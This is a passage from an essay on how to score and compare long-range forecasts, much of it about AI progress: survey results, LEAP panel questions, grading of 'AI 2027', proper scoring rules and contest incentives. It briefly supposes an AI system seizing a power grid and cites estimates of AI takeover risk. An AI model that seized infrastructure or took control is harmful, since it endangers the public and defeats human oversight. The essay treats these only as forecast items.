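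One exception is a set of political forecasts that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, collected in 1988 and 1997. Forecasters estimated the chance that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they did the same for changes in national borders. The last of these forecasts resolved in 2022, and *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how they scored. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

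| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: "no change" | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

As with forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, both the forecasters and the "no change" baseline made larger errors at longer horizons. Even at 25 years, the nuclear experts' error was less than half the baseline's. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did become declared nuclear powers, compared with 52% from the other forecasters. The nuclear experts also raised fewer false alarms, but expertise made no difference in forecasts about borders.

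This is the best evidence here that a forecaster who is ahead after five years can stay ahead for 25, but it is limited. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and the study had four nuclear experts in 1988 and eleven in 1997. The forecasts were also cumulative, so the later scores partly repeat the earlier ones. For example, Pakistan's 1998 tests counted at all three horizons in favour of anyone who had given them a high probability in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose things that change slowly, such as national borders, to give forecasters a fair chance, and AI has changed much faster than those.

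They also tried to use the record to improve a forecast that is still open. In 1997, the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No weapon was used, so the experts scored better. But the two groups' forecasts for the period to 2097 were 40% and 42%, so favoring the experts barely changes the forecast.

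The experts' lead on nuclear war was also fragile, because a war before 2007 would have given them a worse average Brier score (0.85) than the others (0.73). Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophic risks, because it penalises a forecaster much more heavily than the Brier score does for giving a tiny probability to something that occurs.

### The AI Digest survey

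The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 for forecasts about 2025, so the outcomes arrived within about a year. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions, and Epoch AI reports the results.

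| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
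| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The medians for most benchmarks were good, and two were almost exact. Some of this was luck. In December 2024, partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it. Combining the two groups produced a nearly perfect forecast.

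Respondents did worse on the real-world questions. The three companies' total annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was nearly twice the median forecast. The organisers had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the three companies' total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew almost fivefold, so even someone who started from the right figure and expected it to triple, to $19.2 billion, would have forecast too low.

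Epoch AI also compared people by when they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who expected this by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time if the groups were equally good. The survey therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's timeline.

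It was also a narrow test of timelines, because few respondents thought such machines would take many decades. Half expected them by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four in five of the "later" group still expected them within 16 years.

Another set of questions depended on how OpenAI rated the dangers of its own models. Respondents gave a 30% chance that the company would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025. OpenAI rewrote its rating system that April, and in May Binksmith and colleagues said the question would resolve as ambiguous. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes. The question about persuasion never resolved because OpenAI had dropped that category. A proxy question is risky if the company it concerns can redefine the outcome before the deadline.

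### Benchmarks and real-world effects

Benchmark scores were easier to forecast than AI's effects because forecasters had a series of past scores to extend, but much less data on effects. A benchmark score can also rise without a matching effect in the world, because test tasks are usually simpler than real work. RE-Bench, for example, tests AI research skills with self-contained tasks that give quick, clear feedback, while real AI research can involve many parallel tasks and millions of lines of code.

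Lifland and Erdil could both forecast RE-Bench correctly and still disagree about when AI will automate research. To learn which of them is right, an organiser needs proxy questions about AI's effects on research, such as how many hours of work researchers hand over to AI or whether fewer people produce the same results.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, has suggested that AI models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI notes that the revenue figure counts against the second half of his claim. Respondents were unusually optimistic about AI progress, yet they forecast only about half of what customers were paying. Revenue measures usefulness more directly than a test score does, though a business may pay to try a system that it later drops.

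### Searching for questions that divide two camps

A conditional question tree is one way to find better proxies. The long-range question is at the top, with earlier events on the branches below it. For each event, a forecaster estimates how likely it is, and how likely the long-range outcome would be if the event happens and if it doesn't. The table shows two events for a forecaster who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%.

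| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not | Average change in her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems do most AI research | 25% | 25% | 5% | 7.5 points |
| An AI system seizes a power grid | 1% | 50% | 9.6% | 0.8 points |

The average change weights each possible shift by how likely it is. The power-grid event would alarm her far more, but she expects to learn much more from the question about AI research.

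A tree can also show where two people disagree when their final forecasts are the same. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 forecasting whether North Korea would have nuclear weapons in ten years. One gives the state a 20% chance of surviving, and a 90% chance of having the weapons if it does. The other reverses the two numbers. Both arrive at 18%, so a scorer who saw only that figure would rank them equal. North Korea survived and tested a weapon in 2006, so each forecaster would have been nearly right about one branch and badly wrong about the other.

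In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with 22 people who held very different views of AI. The concerned group, all of them experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would, on average, change their beliefs the most.

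When views are this far apart, no event that a consistent sceptic considers likely could persuade her. If an event would raise her estimate from 0.12% to 20%, she must think it at most 0.6% likely, because 0.6% × 20% = 0.12%. An event she considers 10% likely could raise her estimate to at most 1.2%. She can be open-minded and still expect almost nothing before 2030 to change her view much.

Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival camps make "reputational bets". Each camp would first restate the other's case to the other's satisfaction and agree to limits on how it may explain away bad results. Both would then state how likely they think each possible result is. In their example, sceptics of long-range forecasting put a 10% chance on a study finding that experts have a large advantage in forecasts more than 25 years ahead, and optimists put 50%. A reader who starts out giving the optimists'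 view a 50% chance should raise that to 83% if the study finds such an advantage and lower it to 36% if it doesn't. Outside reviewers would then judge whether the losing side had changed its mind or found an excuse. Each side would also choose some of the questions, so neither could fill the test with easy ones.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has been collecting shorter-range forecasts since June 2025 through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from universities, industry and policy organisations. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Many questions have several deadlines, such as 2027, 2030 and 2040, so part of a long-range forecast can be scored early. Some questions are about AI's effects on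 the world. For example, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024.

The panel underestimated AI in some early results. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems, so the score is not very precise.

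In April and May 2026, panellists forecast the length of software task that AI models would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures this length by how long the task takes a human expert. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

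These results overstate how often the panel was too low. When people forecast what the record score will be at the end of a year, a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong in May, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. The two kinds of error can be counted fairly only after all the questions with the same deadline have resolved.

Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among those who answered in both 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The organisers considered the question too subjective to resolve, so no outcome can show whether the change was an improvement.

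LEAP will resolve some of its long-range questions according to the panel's own opinion. For instance, AGI will count as having arrived when more than half the panellists agree that it exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050.

Such questions are easy to misread. Panellists also forecast what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and their average answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panellist who is sure that opinion will split 23 to 77 gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everybody will say "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

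### The Millennium Prize question

For LEAP's most dramatic test so far, panellists in August and September 2025 estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for these seven problems, which include P versus NP, and mathematicians had solved only one. The forecasts below are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), and the last two columns give the median expert's Brier score for each possible resolution.

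| Deadline (end of year) | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers and one of the seven problems. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he released it as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Two organisations that support Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day.

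The proof does not automatically settle LEAP's question. The terms that Murphy and colleagues published require credible reports from the Clay Institute that a solution has been found, either by AI or by people who testify to substantial help from AI. If people found it with AI's help, a majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI-assisted part is original, important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI". If Clay makes no such report by a deadline, the answer for that deadline is no.

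AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), published on 6 December, reports that in its first response the institute called the proof historic but is withholding the prize. Its rules also require that mathematicians understand a proof and that the proof gain broad acceptance. But LEAP's terms require a report that a solution exists and do not mention payment of the prize. Someone at the Forecasting Research Institute will have to decide whether Clay's statement is enough to meet those terms.

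The specialists would also have a decision to make. Alpöge describes guiding the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude's help was clearly important, but it is harder to say whether he would have found the proof without it.

Many panellists gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 because another Clay rule requires at least two years between publication of a solution and an award. Others doubted that current AI could do creative mathematics. If the 2027 question resolves as no, both groups will score well, although events have already contradicted the second group's reason. Panellists who gave high probabilities often cited Google DeepMind's work on a different Millennium problem, the Navier–Stokes equation. If the question resolves as yes, many of them will have been right for a reason that turned out not to matter.

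This was a good proxy question by the likelihood-ratio test, because experts disagreed so much. An observer who equally trusted an expert at 20% for 2027 and one at 3% should move to 87% in favour of the first if the answer is yes, and to 55% in favour of the second if it is no. But the proof already exists, and the answer now depends on institutional decisions. If the organisers had asked separately whether a machine-checked proof would exist, they could have scored that forecast in November 2026.

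## What a track record in AI forecasting can show

LEAP's organisers set their questions before anyone knew the answers, but most public forecasts about AI began as sentences in an essay, a scenario or an annual review. To build a track record from them, someone has to pick the sentences that count as forecasts, decide what each one meant, grade it, and choose a baseline for the total score. Each step takes judgement, and forecasters often do this work themselves.

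### A scenario from 2021

In August 2021, fifteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story describing AI's progress year by year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the story's claims about 2022 to 2024.

| Year described | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
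| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

This is an impressive result for a story written so early, though the share of claims that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The grades are also rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, who later published *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. One of the 35 claims was that "the hype is building". A sentence giving the size, cost, training time and chip use of the largest models could count as one claim or four. The grader listed a claim that hype would fade in 2024 among the worst misses, but a reader thought it was "completely on the money".

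Using a language model did not make the grading more objective. When the grader asked OpenAI's o3-mini to find and grade the claims for 2022 and 2023, the model merged separate claims and invented deadlines. Its grades differed from the human grades by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2.

Kokotajlo reviewed the story with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had expected AI companies' revenue to cover their training costs by 2023, models to write notes to themselves before answering, and AI assistants to arrive in 2026. He had also expected new chip factories sooner than they came, and a flood of AI propaganda that would split the internet into separate political camps. He called his claims about factories "insufficiently quantitative" to judge properly. He thought he was probably wrong about propaganda, but that the effect might have been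 as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing.

The scenario helped Kokotajlo's reputation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says it could easily be mistaken for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", and presents OpenAI's decision to hire him a year later as a sign that others had noticed. But when OpenAI hired him, only the claims about 2022, 9 of the 35, could have been checked. The company may have valued his reasoning, but it could not yet have known how accurate his claims about 2023 and 2024 would be. In 2025, the biographies published with *AI 2027* introduced him as someone "whose previous AI predictions have held up well".

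People remember this scenario partly because it turned out well. If a hundred people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one of them gets nine or more right. Kokotajlo's claims were much harder to get right than coin tosses, so luck is unlikely to explain his whole record, but it may explain part of it. Sempere quotes a review of futurists by the programmer Dan Luu, who found that poor predictors often cite a few past successes to sell their next predictions. A fairer test is to grade the predictions a forecaster made after becoming known for being right.

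### Grading *AI 2027* by its pace

Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) compared the scenario's first nine months with what had happened. It measured the pace of progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means that events kept up and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast.

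| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They got this figure by averaging within categories first, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave 75%, and their median was 84%. They preferred the category method because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. This reason is sensible, and the method gave them a lower grade than the other two.

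The choice affects the forecast that people care about. *AI 2027* predicts that AI progress will take off from the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, the take-off would come after 32 months, in December 2027, and at 84% it would come in May 2027.

Single measures also left room for judgement. Progress on METR's measure of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was 1.04 times the pace of one curve from the group's model and 0.66 times the pace of another. The second curve, which the group had originally published, contained an error. On SWE-bench, Lifland and Kokotajlo put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at 74.5%, while *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) puts it at 80% and calls the scenario's prediction remarkably close. The best score was 72% when the scenario appeared, and the scenario predicted a rise of 13 points, so the model had covered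 either 2.5 or 8 of those points.

One of the lowest grades, 17%, was for "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up AI research, which nobody can observe directly. The blog Second Thoughts first took the grade to mean that uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Kokotajlo replied that the group had since lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025, and that this accounted for most of the shortfall. To take invented figures, suppose a forecaster believes uplift is 1.2 and predicts that it will rise by 0.3 in a year. A year later, she decides that it was 1.05 at the start and is now 1.25. Uplift has then risen by 0.05 from her original starting estimate, or 17% of the predicted rise, but by 0.2 from the corrected one, or 67%. The 17% combines her error about the starting level with her error about the rise, and both errors are worth knowing.

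AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace at 70–90%. The rise from 65% doesn't show how much progress sped up, because the two grades cover different questions. The group had dropped the older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which *AI 2027* had done badly, and had split uplift into two measures. It judged the scenario's account of early 2026 "very on-point" and its account of mid-2026 "more of a miss", mainly because China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort. It also judged that the scenario was "basically right" to place Chinese models about six months behind. One version of the update supports this with a measured gap of seven months and another with a gap of four. Both are fairly close to six, but the group had not said beforehand how close the measured gap had to be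 for the prediction to count as right.

Grading by pace is a reasonable way to adjust a scenario, which is the group's main use for it. It is a weaker test of a forecaster because it usually counts an unfulfilled prediction as late rather than wrong, and it doesn't compare the forecast with a rival. A rival who had predicted progress at half the scenario's speed would have been closer than *AI 2027*, too slow by a factor of 1.3 rather than too fast by a factor of about 1.5.

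It is also unclear whose forecast *AI 2027* was. The scenario had a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, but Lifland's own median was 2030, and he now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth than December 2028, the date from the group's model. FutureSearch (2025), which helped to produce the timeline forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. If critics fault the scenario's dates, its authors can point to their own medians instead. In August the group also announced that its forecasts would now assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. If a government slows development, those forecasts will not resolve.

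### Hits, partials and misses

The longest record is that of the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. The report gives a reason for each verdict and never edits the original wording. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. A partial is a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition. For example, the report predicted that opposition to data centres would become a US campaign issue and affect the 2026 election results. It did become a campaign issue, but the report graded the prediction a partial because of the second condition.

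The value given to a partial makes a large difference, especially for the most recent predictions.

| Predictions | No credit for partials | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 69 | 48% | 57% | 67% |
| The ten made in 2025 | 20% | 45% | 70% |

None of these percentages shows skill without a comparison. Under the strict rule, someone who bet against every prediction would have been right 36 times out of 69, or 52%, narrowly beating the authors' 48%. They argue that this is the wrong test because most of their predictions are of unusual events, and predicting that nothing unusual happens "would score well and say nothing". They may be right, since a 48% hit rate would be excellent for events that each had a 15% chance. But they did not publish probabilities, so a reader can't tell how unlikely they thought each event was.

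The authors say their misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become part of the US–China trade war within a year. This took until about 2022, and they still count the prediction as a miss. One of their open predictions reads, in full, "AGI 2027". Unless they define AGI before the deadline, they will have to choose a definition when they already know whether it would make the prediction right or wrong.

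An outside grader has less reason to be generous but still has to make the same choices. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027 in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In March 2026, *How did Leo do?* (Harris, 2026) called revenue the essay's clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the best figure was $60 billion. A reader pointed out that mid-2026 had not arrived, and Harris agreed that the rating was a bit harsh and softened the wording. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also states what evidence would change each verdict, so readers can later check whether the grader kept to those rules.

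### Two older records

Records are more trustworthy when someone other than the forecasters writes the questions in advance. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

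The combined forecasts narrowly beat a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the allowed range. Their average log score was 0.70, where the even forecast scores 0 and higher is better, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus. The AI questions may have been harder. Prieto also doubts that some of them measured AI progress. One was about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The questions also covered the number of new papers over six months, which may depend mainly on conference dates.

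In 2016, AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. In February 2023, a reviewer judged that AI had achieved ten of them, while the researchers' median answers implied about nine. Those answers had a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have worsened to 0.26 if every predicted date had been 1.5 times as far away, and to 0.29 if every date had been closer by the same factor, so the researchers' overall timing was good.

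But someone who gave every task the same 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored 0.22. By this comparison, the researchers knew roughly how many tasks AI would achieve but little about which ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them because the reviewer rounded most of their probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%. The grades were also uncertain, because the survey counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could achieve it within a year of choosing to, which outsiders can't see. When readers persuaded the reviewer to change two verdicts, the researchers' score worsened from 0.19 to 0.21, a larger change than the difference between their score and the score from guessing 28% every time.

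### Sceptics under the same rules

People who expect slow progress often predict that something will not happen before a certain date. Like Fortnow's prediction about P versus NP, such a forecast can fail at any time but can't succeed until the deadline, and the opposite is true of a forecast that the event will happen. Counting only the claims that have resolved so far in a ledger of public forecasts, such as the AI Prophecy Index (2025), therefore gives a misleading hit rate. Suppose an optimist predicts that 20 things will happen within five years, a sceptic denies all 20, and each has a 50% chance of happening, spread evenly over the period. After two years, about four have happened and the rest are unresolved. The optimist has a hit rate of 100% and the sceptic 0%, although both will probably end up near 50%.

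Vague wording makes sceptics' forecasts as hard to score as optimists'. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, written in response to *AI 2027*, predicts that the market for AI companions will at least double, which readers can check once they choose a source for the figures. It also predicts that AI will not be writing "good books or well-respected articles" and that none of the "sci-fi Hollywood stuff" in *AI 2027* will come true. Its author could defend either of these claims after almost any outcome. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist known for doubting claims of fast progress, published a list of dated predictions in January 2018 and has repeatedly graded them himself. In a discussion of his *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, readers complained of "lawyering" to make the predictions seem accurate, and others have made similar complaints about the AI Futures Project's grades.

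A better example is a forecast about Anthropic's prediction that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a safety researcher makes the prediction precise enough to grade and gives it about a 6% chance. His Brier score will be 0.0036 if Anthropic is wrong and 0.88 if it is right. Anthropic didn't give a comparable probability, but if it meant 70%, the absence of powerful AI by the deadline would favour the researcher's forecast over Anthropic's by about 3 to 1.

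Some sceptics' forecasts have already proved wrong, including those of the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament who doubted that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

### How many questions it takes

Even with perfect grading, a good forecaster can lose to a mediocre one by luck. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) simulated contests of 100 questions in which he knew the true probabilities. A forecaster whose probabilities were typically 10 percentage points from the truth had about a 75% chance of outscoring one who was typically 15 points off, and about a 90% chance of outscoring one who was 20 points off.

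The number of independent questions needed to tell two forecasters apart is roughly

*n* ≈ (2.8 × *s* / *d*)²

Here *d* is the average difference between their Brier scores, and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference from one question to the next. The factor 2.8 gives the better forecaster an 80% chance of a lead that is statistically significant at the 5% level. Suppose a good forecaster is typically 10 percentage points from the true probability and an average one 20 points. Then *d* is 0.2² − 0.1² = 0.03. If their errors are independent and the questions are like those in Aldous's simulation, *s* is about 0.18, and it takes about 280 questions to tell them apart. If the average forecaster is typically 15 points off, it takes about 1,100.

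Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* reaches a similar conclusion by simulation. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard test detected the difference less than half the time. None of the AI forecasters above has more than 69 graded predictions.

The outcomes of questions about AI are also far from independent, since one better model can change several of them at once. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation *ρ*, then *n* questions provide as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. If that correlation is 0.1, then 100 questions provide as much information as about nine independent ones, and adding more questions can never raise that number above ten. To get more information than that, an organiser has to ask about outcomes that have different causes, or collect forecasts over many years.

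### Quiet years

Track records are weakest for catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 2% chance each year and another gives it 10%, and five years pass without one. The first forecaster considered this outcome more likely, by a factor of

(0.98 / 0.90)⁵ ≈ 1.5

After five quiet years, an observer who began by trusting both forecasters equally should give the first a 60% chance of being right. The evidence would favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1 only after 35 quiet years. If the catastrophe came in the sixth year, it would favour the second forecaster by 5 to 1, more than cancelling the evidence from the five quiet years.

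Someone who warns of a 10% annual risk may look foolish after five years without the event, although that would happen 59% of the time if the warning was exactly right. Christiano's estimate of about a 10% risk of an AI takeover within a year is a forecast of this kind. A 2027 without a takeover would be evidence in favour of a rival who said 1%, but only by 1.1 to 1.

### Contests that reward the wrong forecast

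Organisers often use contests to find good forecasters, but the winner of a large contest may not be among the best. In one of Aldous's simulations, 300 contestants ranged from perfect to 30 points off. The winner was most likely to be around the hundredth most accurate, and the very best contestants never won. The best contestants gave nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same scores, while a few of the many less accurate contestants happened to err in the direction of the outcomes. When Aldous made even the best contestants inaccurate, they became the most likely to win, but they still won less often than one might expect. He acknowledges that his main model leaves out the fact that real contestants see the same evidence and tend to make similar errors.

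A contestant can sometimes improve her chance of winning a forecasting contest by misreporting what she believes. Suppose ten people forecast a single event with a 70% chance, and nine of them say 70%. If the tenth also says 70%, she ties with everyone and has a 10% chance of winning a prize drawn by lot. Saying 0% gives her a 30% chance of winning outright, because she wins if the event doesn't happen. The Brier score is still proper, but she is trying to finish first rather than minimise her expected score.

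Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, measured this effect in a simulated contest with five questions, 30 rivals and prizes for the top three. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities won a prize 13.5% of the time by reporting them and 17.3% of the time by distorting two of them. Distorting a single forecast helped much less once the contest had about ten questions.

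They also found that the rule used at the time by Good Judgment Open, a large public platform, was not proper. The platform averaged a forecaster's Brier scores over the days that a question was open. If the event happened early, the question closed and the early forecasts made up the whole score. If it didn't, they made up only a small part. Take an event that has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and otherwise leaves the question open for a year. A forecaster who reports *q* for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards expects a score of

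0.1 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *q*²

If she reports her true belief of 10%, this is 0.081. If she reports 74%, it falls to 0.026, the lowest she can get. Many questions about AI have this form, because they ask whether something will happen by a distant date and close as soon as it does.

Other incentives are weaker but more common. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 can expect to worsen it by forecasting any event with a true chance between 20% and 80%, even if she knows the chance exactly. She therefore does better to skip the most uncertain questions. Prizes also discourage forecasters from sharing what they know. In 2021, nine of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast. Slow questions also distort incentives. One leading forecaster wrote that, on a question about antitrust lawsuits against technology companies,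 a yes would soon earn him many points, while a no would probably take five years, by which time he wouldn't care about his score.

### Whether a bad record costs anything

No published study appears to have measured whether AI forecasters lose influence when their forecasts fail. Most of the available examples show forecasters gaining credit for success, as Kokotajlo did for his 2021 scenario. Forecasters can also earn credit by admitting a miss. When Lifland and Kokotajlo published their grade of 65%, one reader called public self-grading "the most credible thing a forecasting project can do". A critic of Anthropic at Redwood Research thinks the company deserves some credit for making a prediction at all, even though he expects the prediction to fail.

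If these reactions are typical, moderate errors do little harm to forecasters who publish their grades. The reactions are little evidence about forecasters who never check their predictions, who may well have worse records. Published scorecards leave these forecasters out, so a study of how errors affect forecasters would miss the people for whom the question matters most if it relied on scorecards. A better study would choose prominent forecasters before their predictions came due, grade them all by the same rules, and count how often journalists, companies and legislators consulted each one before and after. It would also need to follow rivals who had not made the same mistake, because a forecaster can remain prominent after a serious error for reasons unrelated to accuracy, as IHME did with its pandemic model.

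## Scoring forecasts without waiting for the outcome

Track records in AI forecasting are short, and no forecaster can build one on events such as human extinction. An organiser who can't wait for an outcome can instead score people against other people's forecasts, which takes only days. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed and tested one way to do this:

1. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that cannot communicate.
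2. Everyone forecasts the same question, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years.
3. The organiser takes the median of each team's forecasts.
4. Each person earns more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median, measured by the squared distance.

The calculation uses the other team's median instead of the true answer. If that median is 12% for some risk, a forecaster who says 10% has a squared error of 0.0004, and one who says 30% has a squared error of 0.0324.

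### Why honest effort can pay

Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths. An answer of zero takes no effort, 100 million takes a quick web search, and 500 million takes serious modelling. Agreeing on any of these answers is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can do better by changing only their own answer, because they would then lose the prize. The prize alone therefore gives them no reason to prefer the careful answer.

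The lazy equilibria disappear if Anna always does the work, Bob and Charlie know that at least one person will, and everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too. This is why the method relies on people with proven records, who have reason to expect effort from one another. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, the same logic works against a tournament with many weak forecasters, because the strong forecasters will predict the weak ones' answer and everyone will converge on it.

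A more general model allows a forecaster to care about both the truth and the prize. Each forecaster gets a noisy estimate of the truth, which becomes more precise the more effort she makes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give her best forecast as

forecast = [*α* / (*α* + *π*)] × her estimate of the truth + [*π* / (*α* + *π*)] × the average she expects from the others

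Here *α* is how much she cares about the truth and *π* is the size of the prize. If she thinks the others are as likely to guess too high as too low, her best guess at their average is her own estimate, so she reports that. A larger prize then encourages more effort without making her less honest.

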